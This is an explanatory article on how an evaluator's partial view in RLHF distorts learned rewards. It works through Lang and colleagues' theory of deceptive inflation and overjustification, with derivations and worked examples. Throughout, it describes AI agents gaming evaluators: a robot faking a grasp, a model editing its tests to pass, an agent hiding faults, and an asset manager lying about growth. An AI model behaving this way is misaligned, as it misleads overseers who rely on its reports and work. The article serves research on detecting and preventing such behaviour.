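# Partial observability as a source of error in proxy rewards

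## Rewards, proxies and what the evaluator sees

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a numerical score (the reward) for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so developers ask people to judge the agent's behaviour and turn those judgments into a score. These people often see only part of what happened. Their judgments then measure how the behaviour looked, so training pushes the agent towards whatever looks good to them.

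OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short video clips of an agent and picks the better one. In one task, the agent controlled a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball. This looked like grasping from the single camera angle, so the evaluators preferred it and the agent was rewarded without gripping the ball. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. DeepMind (2020) used the case to illustrate how a learned reward can go wrong because of the human feedback behind it.

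The case supplies most of the vocabulary that the theory needs. The *state* is everything that is true of the environment at one moment, whether or not anyone sees it. For the robot it includes the position of the fingers and of the ball, and with them the distance between the two along the camera's line of sight. Each state deserves some score by the evaluator's own values, its *true reward*: high when the fingers close around the ball, low when they hang in front of it. Adding up the true rewards over an *episode*, one run of the task from start to finish, gives the *true return*. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it as

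$$G(\vec{s}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

where $\vec{s}$ is the sequence of states $s_0, \ldots, s_T$ in the episode and $R(s_t)$ is the true reward of the state at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, lets later steps count for less; at $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Because chance plays a part, one policy can produce many different episodes. The policy's *true value* $J$ is its expected true return, the average of $G$ over those episodes. Ideally, training would find the policy with the highest $J$, but the grasping robot's training process had no access to $R$. It used a *proxy reward*, a score that replaces the true reward in training. The proxy was a neural network's estimate of what the human judges would like.

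The *evaluator* is the person, model or program whose judgments become the training reward. An *observation function* $O$ takes a state and returns what the evaluator sees of it. In the robot's case $O$ was the camera, which flattened three dimensions into two. A closed grip and an empty hand in front of the ball have different true rewards, but they looked nearly the same on camera. The evaluator's *belief* $B$ assigns a probability to each state sequence that the evaluator thinks possible given the observation. Lang and colleagues put almost no restriction on the belief except that the probabilities add up to 1, so the evaluator may reason carefully from knowledge of the environment or jump to conclusions. The people who judged the robot's clips evidently put most of their probability on a grasp. An evaluator who knew that the robot could fake a grasp by placing its hand in front of the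 ball would have rated the same picture lower.

It is hard to say how much of the robot's error came from missing information. Video contains some depth cues, and the white lines helped people estimate a distance that they might have worked out unaided with more care. Missing information is more clearly the cause when the deciding fact never reaches the evaluator, so that neither time nor expertise would recover it.

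### How comparisons become a reward

The robot's training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Earlier researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), RLHF has since become the predominant method for aligning large language models, or making them behave as people want.

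The agent starts by acting at random. The system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The system then trains a neural network, the reward model, to give scores that predict these choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn high scores from this model, and the cycle repeats with new clips from the improved policy. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

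The loop takes little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison. In simulated robotics, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The reward model extended their judgments to the rest, and would extend a consistent mistake in the same way.

To get numbers out of choices, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, is that the evaluator tends to pick the episode with the higher return but sometimes errs, and errs more often when the two are close:

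$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}\,'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The left side is the probability that the evaluator prefers $\vec{s}$ to $\vec{s}\,'$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The *inverse temperature* $\beta$, a positive number, sets how closely choices follow the difference in return. At $\beta = 1$, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either of two equally good episodes, and chooses the better one 73% of the time if its return is higher by 1 and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. At $\beta = 3$, a difference of 1 raises this to 95%, while near $\beta = 0$ the choices are almost random. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious.

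When the evaluator sees the whole state, these choices contain nearly all the information that training needs. Results proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) imply that the choice probabilities for all pairs of possible episodes determine the true return up to an additive constant.

If the evaluator compares the same two episodes often enough, the fraction of times it chooses one of them converges to the probability of that choice. The sigmoid is one-to-one, so for a given $\beta$ each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the evaluator chooses episode A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Then A's return is 1 higher than B's, B's is 2 higher than C's, and the evaluator should choose A over C about 95% of the time. Comparing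 every pair this way places all the episodes on one scale. Its zero point is undetermined, because adding the same number to every return would not change any choice probability.

The undetermined constant is harmless because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount and so preserves their ranking. The rewards of individual steps are less certain than the returns. In the simplest case, a reward function could add a bonus for entering a state and subtract the same amount for leaving it, and the two would cancel over a whole episode. Researchers call this *potential shaping*, and it doesn't change the best policy either. Skalse and colleagues found that even this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator can compare fragments of episodes of any length, down to single steps.

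The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that comparisons are unlimited and that the evaluator's errors follow the sigmoid rule exactly. The errors are useful because an evaluator who never made one would reveal only the order of the episodes, not the distances between them. Order is not enough where chance is involved. For example, knowing that A is better than B and B better than C does not settle whether an even gamble between A and C is better than getting B for certain. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not follow the rule exactly, but they regard it as an optimistic assumption and expect real evaluators to cause at least as much trouble. They use it as a baseline. If the evaluator has a full view and there is enough data, RLHF finds a policy that is best by the evaluator's own values. If the view is narrower and everything else stays the same, the evaluator's choices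 instead reflect the *observation return*, which is the return that an episode seems to have to someone with that view and belief.

### Why researchers build testbeds

The robot's failure would have been obvious from the side. Most failures are harder to catch because the true reward is usually not available for comparison. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that outside the laboratory the true reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes to get. Researchers therefore build *testbeds*, experimental environments in which they know both the proxy reward and the true reward and can measure the gap. The agent trains on the proxy, and the experimenter uses the true reward only to score the result. Leike and colleagues used gridworlds, small boards of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each gridworld has a reward that the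 agent receives and a "performance function" that it never sees.

An experimenter who sees only the proxy reward may be unable to tell a policy that cleans from one that hides dirt. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One conceals any dirt it stands on, and the other carries dirt to the bin. After 40 steps, their average proxy rewards were 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0 and 3.6. Because the policies were scripted, the comparison shows that concealment can earn as much proxy reward as cleaning in this environment, but not whether an agent would learn to conceal dirt during training.

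In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated settings, and the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In a traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small models learned to merge onto the highway from a ramp with only slight disruption. Larger models stopped the merging car, which let the many cars on the highway go faster but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. This raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward, so an evaluator who saw only the proxy would have thought the agent was improving.

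Gridworlds also give researchers more control. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observe that most known cases of AI systems gaming their rewards were discovered after the fact, in large proprietary models that outsiders cannot retrain. They rewrote the gridworlds as text so that language models could play them. In one, a penalty for taking a dangerous shortcut applies only while a supervisor is present, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the reward it could earn and 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts did not explain the goal, so the model may simply have been confused. A test in another environment partly supports this explanation. Telling a different model its goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that a stronger model reached without being told.

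*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements for a good testbed: the proxy and the true reward must be able to differ, and the true reward must be easy to compute exactly. Ordinary mathematics problems fail the first requirement because matching the right answer is very nearly the goal itself. Large, realistic environments for AI agents fail the second because finding out whether the agent really did the job takes laborious judgment. In the paper's testbed, a language model must combine given numbers into an expression that hits a target. It writes the expression in one file and can also edit the file that tests it. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic works for the original problem. Since both are exact, the researchers could trace cheating to its cause. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on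 worked examples, about 1.2% of which cheated, and then trained it on the proxy. By the end of training, the model cheated in 96.3% of its final attempts.

When no exact true reward exists, experimenters sometimes use a stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, because reliable human labels are expensive, and trains smaller models on its labels. This setup can measure how far a proxy drifts from the large model, but not whether the large model is right about what people want.

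### Three meanings of partial observability

Researchers use the phrase "partial observability" for three different gaps in what someone or something knows, and the three call for different repairs.

In its oldest sense, partial observability means that the agent receives only noisy signals of a hidden state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses how mistakes in estimating that state carry over into a reward learned from comparisons. The term can also mean that the learning algorithm lacks facts about the evaluator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) considers people whose preferences vary with the day of the week while the reward model never receives the date.

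The robot hand is a third case, in which the evaluator saw too little. An agent that knew exactly where its fingers were would have had the same incentive to hover. Lang and colleagues isolate this situation by giving the trained policy the full state and the evaluator only observations. They have in mind assistants such as ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages that the system read. Their model also has a single evaluator whose values never change. Together, these choices close the other two gaps, so any error in the learned reward has to come from what the evaluator could not see and what the evaluator assumed about it.

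## How a partial view becomes the training reward

In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator sees part of an episode, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the episode based on that belief. To use invented numbers for the robot hand, suppose an episode has a true return of 4 if the robot grips the ball, and 0 if it only hovers in front of the ball or knocks it away in plain sight.

### From episode to learned return

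The robot acts and produces a state sequence $\vec{s}$. The evaluator receives the observation sequence $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, which consists of the picture $O(s_t)$ at each step. The evaluator knows that the pictures leave something out, and cares about the ball, not about the pictures. So the evaluator asks which state sequences could lie behind them, weights the true return of each by its probability under the belief $B$, and arrives at an expected return:

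$$(B \cdot G)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s})$$

The product on the left multiplies $B$, a table of probabilities with a row for each observation sequence and a column for each state sequence, by the list of true returns. If an evaluator sees an apparent grip and thinks the robot is 75% likely to be gripping the ball and 25% likely to be hovering, the expected return is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. If the ball rolls away, the evaluator has no doubt about what happened, so the expected return is 0.

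The evaluator then compares two episodes by the Boltzmann rule, with expected returns in place of true ones:

$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,((B \cdot G)(\vec{o}) - (B \cdot G)(\vec{o}\,'))\big)$$

At $\beta = 1$, the evaluator prefers the apparent grip to the lost ball about 95% of the time.

Up to this point nobody has made a mistake. The evaluator has done as well as the pictures and the belief allow. The trouble starts with the learning algorithm, which receives the choices and takes for granted that the evaluator saw the full state sequences. It therefore looks for a return function $\tilde{G}$ that satisfies $P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \sigma(\beta(\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) - \tilde{G}(\vec{s}\,')))$. To solve for $\tilde{G}$ it inverts the sigmoid, which means taking the logarithm of the odds. Putting in the probabilities that the evaluator really produced gives

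$$\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) - \tilde{G}(\vec{s}\,') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,')}{P(\vec{s}\,' \succ \vec{s})} = (B \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s})) - (B \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s}\,'))$$

Now hold $\vec{s}\,'$ fixed as a reference episode. Everything that depends on it becomes one constant, the same for every $\vec{s}$. Apart from that harmless constant, the algorithm has learned the observation return:

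$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = (B \cdot G)(\vec{O}(\vec{s}))$$

In the example, the algorithm converts the 95% preference back into a difference of 3 and assigns that difference to the state sequence itself. A real grip and a hover both receive 3, although their true returns are 4 and 0.

Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of this quantity over the episodes that a policy $\pi$ produces. If $P^{\pi}(\vec{s})$ is the probability that the policy produces $\vec{s}$, that average is

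$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})$$

Lang and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that when observations are deterministic, a policy is optimal according to RLHF with unlimited comparisons if it maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The same average can be written in another way, which shows more plainly what training rewards. Let $\bar{B}^{\pi}(\vec{s})$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to $\vec{s}$ on average, over all the episodes that the policy produces. Then

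$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s}), \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} \bar{B}^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, G(\vec{s})$$

A policy earns a high $J$ by making good episodes happen. It earns a high $J_{\text{obs}}$ by making the evaluator believe that they happened.

### What the proposition assumes

Observations are deterministic if a given state always produces the same picture. They can still be ambiguous, since many states may share a picture. Random noise in the camera would invalidate the derivation, because the choice frequencies would then be averages over the possible pictures, and inverting such an average does not generally give the average apparent lead. Suppose an episode looks worth 6 half of the time and 0 the other half, and the evaluator compares it, at $\beta = 1$, with an episode that always looks worth 0. The evaluator chooses the first episode about 75%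 of the time. The algorithm computes a lead of 1.1 from that frequency, while the average apparent lead is 3.

The proposition assumes unlimited comparisons, which means that the algorithm knows the choice probability for every pair of episodes. A real reward model is trained on a tiny sample of pairs and has to generalize to the rest, so it may overestimate or underestimate $G_{\text{obs}}$, the target that the comparisons imply.

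The assumption about the learner is that the algorithm does not account for the evaluator's partial view and does not require a return to be a sum of per-step rewards. $G_{\text{obs}}$ often isn't such a sum, since a clue late in an episode can change what the evaluator thinks of an early step. But many reward models score steps and add up the scores, including the one in the original Atari and robotics work. In a post about the paper, Lang says it is unclear whether such a model could represent $G_{\text{obs}}$, but sets the question aside for convenience, believing the basic picture would not change. This problem does not arise in the usual simplified account of chatbot training, where one prompt and one response make up the whole episode and there is only one reward to learn.

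### Two states behind one picture

$G_{\text{obs}}$ depends on the state sequence only through the observations, so two states that look the same must get the same number. If their true rewards differ, that number is wrong for at least one of them. If the apparent grip gets $x$, the hover's score is too high by $x$ and the real grip's score is too low by $4 - x$. The two errors always add up to 4, the true difference in reward, whatever the evaluator believes. A more trusting evaluator gives a higher $x$, which increases the error on the hover and reduces the error on the real grip.

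A commenter under Lang's post called the underlying point somewhat trivial, arguing that even if the designer knew the evaluator's values exactly and could pick any reward function on observations, the best one might still do arbitrarily badly. Lang agreed, explaining that the Boltzmann rule serves only to extract a return function from choices, and that if the return function on observations were already known, "we'd still be doomed".

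Whether a wrong reward leads to a wrong policy depends on the environment. In Example D.4 of the paper, it necessarily does. The agent starts in one state and has three actions. Actions $a$ and $b$ always lead to end states of the same names. Action $c$ usually leads to end state $c$, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it leads to $a$ instead. State $c$ is the best of the three, and $a$ and $b$ are equally poor. The evaluator can recognise $a$ but cannot tell $b$ from $c$.

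The robot fits this pattern if a real attempt to grip sometimes knocks the ball away. Action $c$ is then the attempt to grip, $b$ is hovering, and $a$ is knocking the ball away on purpose. Let the attempt fail one time in ten, so that its true value is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, against 0 for the other two actions. Suppose training has attached a reward of $x$ to the apparent grip and $y$ to the lost ball:

| Action | True value | Learned value |
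|---|---|---|
| Try to grip | 3.6 | $0.9x + 0.1y$ |
| Hover | 0 | $x$ |
| Knock the ball away | 0 | $y$ |

The learned value of the real attempt always lies between those of the other two actions. If $x$ is larger than $y$, hovering has the highest learned value, because it produces the good picture every time and the real attempt produces it only nine times in ten. If $y$ is larger, knocking the ball away has the highest learned value. If they are equal, all three actions tie and the learned reward does not favour the grip. So the only useful action is never the single best one under the learned reward.

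In this example, Lang and colleagues assume only that the probability of preferring one observation to another and the probability of the reverse preference add up to 1. They do not use the belief or the sigmoid. RLHF would not lead to the right action whatever rule the evaluator used to choose between the pictures, even one designed with full knowledge of the problem.

If instead hovering sometimes knocked the ball away and gripping never did, gripping would produce the good picture more reliably and training would select it, even though the evaluator still couldn't tell the two apart. Lang and colleagues construct such a case in Example D.7. A hidden difference between states therefore always distorts the learned reward, but it ruins the policy only when the worse behaviour produces the good picture at least as reliably as the better one in that environment.

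### Why labels and care do not remove the error

More data reduces a reward model's sampling error, but not its error from partial observability. Suppose evaluators compare clips of a grip with clips of a hover that looks the same. The share of choices for the grip will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50% after 100 comparisons, and within about half a point after 10,000. An evaluator with a full view would choose the grip 98% of the time at $\beta = 1$, but more comparisons will not move the share towards that figure. Additional labels on the same observations only reduce the uncertainty in the algorithm's estimate that the two episodes are worth the same.

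Random errors by evaluators are even less harmful, since under the Boltzmann rule they help to reveal how strongly the evaluator prefers one episode to another. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, Filan doubted that anyone could infer a person's exact preferences from their error rate. Assuming this is possible strengthens the paper's argument, though, because the failures appear even when the evaluator's noise is as helpful as possible.

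A third possibility is that the evaluator reasons badly, for instance by trusting appearances too much. Better reasoning helps in that case and can change the size of the error. In the robot example, an evaluator who thinks the apparent grip has a 25% chance of being real values the picture at 1, and one who thinks it has a 75% chance values it at 3. Both may be reasonable, because they see the same picture but had different expectations of the robot beforehand. In Emmons's extreme case, a robot works in a room without a camera. An evaluator may have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what robots do there, meaning that the probabilities match the real frequencies, and still be unable to give useful feedback about what this robot did.

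Lang and colleagues give a fuller demonstration in Example D.6, where the evaluator correctly updates beliefs from evidence using Bayes' rule. The example is abstract, but a machine can illustrate it. At the start of each episode, the machine is either faulty or working, with equal probability, and it looks the same from outside. A working machine runs for one step and switches off. If the machine is faulty, the agent can either switch it off after one step or repair it so that it runs properly for a second step and then switches off. The evaluator sees only whether the machine is running. A two-step run shows that the machine was faulty, but a one-step run may have come from a working machine or from a faulty one that the agent switched off.

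Suppose the reward is 2 for a step in which the machine works, −10 for a step in which it is faulty, and 0 for a step in which it is switched off, with a discount factor of 0.5. An episode that starts with a working machine has a return of 2. An episode that starts with a fault has a return of −10 if the agent switches the machine off and −10 + 0.5 × 2 = −9 if the agent repairs it. Repairing is the better policy, with a true value of −3.5 compared with −4 for switching off.

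The evaluator correctly rates a two-step run at −9. Its rating of a one-step run depends on what it expects the agent to do with faults. If repairing and switching off seem equally likely, the evaluator expects a third of one-step runs to hide a fault, so it rates them at ⅓ × (−10) + ⅔ × 2 = −2. Because this is far better than −9, the agent learns in training to switch faulty machines off, which hides the fault, instead of repairing them. Later sections define this failure, *deceptive inflation*, and its counterpart, *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a lower return to make good luck visible. The same environment produces overjustification with different rewards.

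### A belief that follows the policy

The machine example shows how much the evaluator would have to know about the agent's actual behavior to avoid the error. The table gives the apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ of each policy under different beliefs about how the agent treats faults.

| Evaluator's belief | Switching off | Repairing | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs half of the time | −2 | −5.5 | Switching off |
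| The agent always switches off | −4 | −6.5 | Switching off |
| The agent always repairs | 2 | −3.5 | Switching off |
| Whatever the policy under judgment really does | −4 | −3.5 | Repairing |
| *True value* | −4 | −3.5 | |

In the second row, the evaluator is right about the agent that training has produced and rates it at exactly its true value. The reward still doesn't favor changing that policy, because the same belief undervalues repairing by 3. The evaluator must be right about each alternative as well as the current policy, and only the fourth row meets that condition.

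Lang and colleagues prove the general version as Proposition D.1. If the evaluator knows the policy, knows how the environment behaves and applies Bayes' rule, then $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$. The reason lies in the average belief $\bar{B}^{\pi}$. After each observation the evaluator holds the correct probabilities for what lies behind it. Averaged over observations, as often as the policy produces them, these give back the probabilities with which the episodes really occur:

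$$\bar{B}^{\pi}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{o}} B^{\pi}(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, P^{\pi}(\vec{o}) = P^{\pi}(\vec{s})$$

Here $B^{\pi}$ is the belief of an evaluator who knows $\pi$, and $P^{\pi}(\vec{o})$ is the probability that the policy leads to the observation sequence $\vec{o}$. Replacing $\bar{B}^{\pi}$ by $P^{\pi}$ in the formula for $J_{\text{obs}}$ gives $J$. The proof does not require the observations to be deterministic or informative. Even an evaluator who sees nothing can work out the policy's average return from the policy itself.

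The result holds for averages, but single episodes may still get the wrong score. When the agent switches every faulty machine off, the informed evaluator rates each run at −4. This is 6 too high for the faulty machines and 6 too low for the working ones, so the errors cancel on average.

The argument about two states with one picture does not apply to such an evaluator, whose judgment depends on the policy as well as the picture. The evaluator values a one-step run at −4 if the agent switches faults off and at 2 if it repairs them. Standard RLHF cannot represent this difference, because it fits one return to each episode regardless of which agent produced it. Lang and colleagues regard the proposition's assumptions as unrealistic and base no other result on them. The proposition still establishes that the error requires both a partial view and a belief that does not track the policy. With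 a full view, the belief has nothing to fill in, and if the belief tracks every policy, the missing information averages out.

Evaluators' beliefs about an agent are hard to keep accurate during training, because their judgments change the agent. In Filan's example, a robot learns to keep proving its honesty if the evaluator thinks it is 80% likely to be deceptive, and learns to deceive if the evaluator thinks this is 1% likely. The evaluator is right only if the belief produces a robot that matches it. Emmons replied that the team had considered treating the belief as a strategic choice, made for the policy it would produce. An evaluator who did this would no longer be reporting an honest estimate, and might do better by overstating the suspicion. The idea has limits in the machine example, where switching off wins in all three rows with a fixed belief and would also win under any mixture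 of those beliefs.

### Realistic evaluators

The exact formula for $G_{\text{obs}}$ assumes that people compute expected returns over every possible history. They do not, and Lang and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations. For example, if evaluators punish uncertainty by rating an ambiguous picture below its expected return, training will maximise a different function. This does not affect Example D.4 or the argument from identical pictures, which holds for every function of the observation.

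Beliefs over whole state sequences are just as implausible. Lang notes that states may ultimately be "snapshots of our entire universe", and supposes that people instead form beliefs about outcomes or features that fit into their heads, such as whether the ball is in the hand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) bases the theory on beliefs about features instead. It attributes the failure of ordinary RLHF to training the reward model on entire trajectories when the evaluator sees only part of them. Even when evaluators form beliefs only about features, one hidden feature is enough to cause errors if it affects the true reward.

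It is harder to say how far the model extends to evaluators who could see everything but cannot take it in. The commenter under Lang's post saw no reason to limit the formalism to people who literally lack information. Emmons had a similar motive and gave the example of a chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent, and so in effect sees the value of positions the opponent never reaches. But Emmons added that the paper proves nothing precise about limited reasoning. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) nevertheless applies $J_{\text{obs}}$ to AI agents whose evaluators lack the time and capacity to assess a full trajectory. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the trouble comes from human uncertainty in general, including uncertainty about the future.

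The formula applies more easily than the conclusion about labels and care when an evaluator has limited time or expertise. An evaluator who skimmed a long log can reread it or ask an expert, and the judgment will then depend on more of the state. The error behaves like a missing observation only while the evaluator's time and expertise are fixed. Lang and colleagues focused on missing observations, which they found easy to model and expected to matter for AI systems that act in complex environments. They left limited time and expertise to later work.

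The model also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and that the evaluator has no information except the observations. In practice, each may know things that the other does not. The commenter suggested a version with two different partial views, because people use evidence from outside the episode. For example, a user might run a program a week after rating it. Lang was not working on that case, but Emmons told Filan that it was a subject for further work. Outside evidence would amount to a better observation function, so it should reduce the error when the evaluator receives it before giving the rating.

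The model understates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent does. The agent therefore cannot simply tell the evaluator how things went. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages a person's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing. That agent writes part of the observation itself, so it can give a good impression without first changing the environment to create one.

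## Deceptive inflation and overjustification: definitions and theorem

The observation return can miss the true return in either direction, and Lang and colleagues measure each direction separately. For an episode $\vec{s}$, the *overestimation error* $E^+$ and the *underestimation error* $E^-$ are

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})\big), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})\big)$$

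Neither error can be negative, and at most one can be positive, since an episode can't look both better and worse than it is. If the robot's apparent grip is rated 3, $E^+$ is 3 when the robot is only hovering and $E^-$ is 1 when the grip is real. Both errors are zero when the ball visibly rolls away.

A policy's errors are the averages over the episodes it produces:

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, E^+(\vec{s}), \qquad \bar{E}^-(\pi) = \sum_{\vec{s}} P^{\pi}(\vec{s})\, E^-(\vec{s})$$

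The policy that really tries to grip the ball, and knocks it away one time in ten, has an average underestimation error of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and an average overestimation error of 0. Hovering has an average overestimation error of 3 and an average underestimation error of 0. Both averages can be positive for the same policy. For the switched-off machines that the evaluator always rated at −4, both averages were 3, so the errors cancelled overall.

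### Four behaviours and two failures

Compared with some other policy, a policy may raise or lower each error, which makes four behaviours.

| Behaviour | What it does to the evaluator's picture | Effect | Does it help the agent's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising $\bar{E}^+$ | Makes results look better than they are | Misleads | Yes |
| Lowering $\bar{E}^+$ | Exposes failures | Informs | No |
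| Raising $\bar{E}^-$ | Hides good work | Misleads | No |
| Lowering $\bar{E}^-$ | Makes good work visible | Informs | Yes |

Training on $J_{\text{obs}}$ thus encourages one behaviour that misleads and one that informs. Lang and colleagues call these inflating and justifying, and define a harmful form of each. A policy $\pi$ exhibits *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

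$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

It exhibits *overjustification* relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The word "deceptive" comes from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of a goal other than truth. The rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$ represents the other goal.

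The term "overjustification" comes from psychology, where the overjustification effect is the loss of a person's own motivation for a task once an outside reward arrives. The term fits only loosely here, since nothing in the definition corresponds to motivation. The paper gives the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work and would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on the report, the advisor knows more about last week, but the two have planned nothing. In Filan's interview, Emmons gave the example of a child who, while cleaning the house, carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents will see it. The cleaning takes longer and the parents can't watch television in peace.

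Filan compared this to costly signalling in economics, in which people spend resources to prove a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that here the evaluator bears the loss, while the agent gets a better rating. He thought overjustification exposes a trade-off between getting work done and knowing that it got done, and did not consider it a new danger. An evaluator with good reason to distrust an agent may accept less work in exchange for that knowledge.

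### What the reference policy does

Both definitions compare a policy with a reference policy. For the reference, Lang and colleagues use a policy that is optimal under the true value $J$. This policy represents what the agent would have done if the evaluator's partial view had not distorted the reward.

Without a sensible reference for comparison, the definition would count almost any behavior as deceptive. Emmons described a test case in which one agent stands still while another reads a phone book aloud. The listener ends up with more true beliefs, but it would be odd to accuse the idle agent of deception. The definitions avoid this by counting only errors about the return, so the phone book matters only if the evaluator cares about it, and by comparing the agent with one that does the task well rather than one that teaches as much as possible. The team considered letting users of the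 definition choose any reference, but decided that the choice changed the definition's meaning too much.

The comparison still has some odd results. As Filan noted, a policy may leave the evaluator with false beliefs and not count as deceptive, provided the truly optimal policy would leave the evaluator with worse ones. Conversely, the optimal policy may keep the evaluator very well informed as a by-product of good work, and an agent that keeps the evaluator less informed can then count as deceptive.

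### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.5 of the paper assumes deterministic observations. If a policy $\pi^*$ maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, then $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof starts from an identity for single episodes:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) - E^-(\vec{s}) = G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})$$

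If the episode looks better than it is, $E^-$ is zero and $E^+$ equals the right side. If it looks worse, $E^+$ is zero and $-E^-$ equals the right side. If it looks exactly as good as it is, both sides are zero. Averaging over the episodes of a policy gives

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Now write this equation for $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ and for $\pi^*$, subtract one from the other, and group the terms:

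$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because the trained policy maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $\pi^*$ does not, while $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$ and the trained policy does not. The left side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets is positive. If the bracket with $\bar{E}^+$ is positive, the overestimation error has risen. $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen, so the policy meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. If the bracket with $\bar{E}^-$ is positive, the underestimation error has fallen. $J$ has also fallen, so the policy meets both conditions for overjustification.

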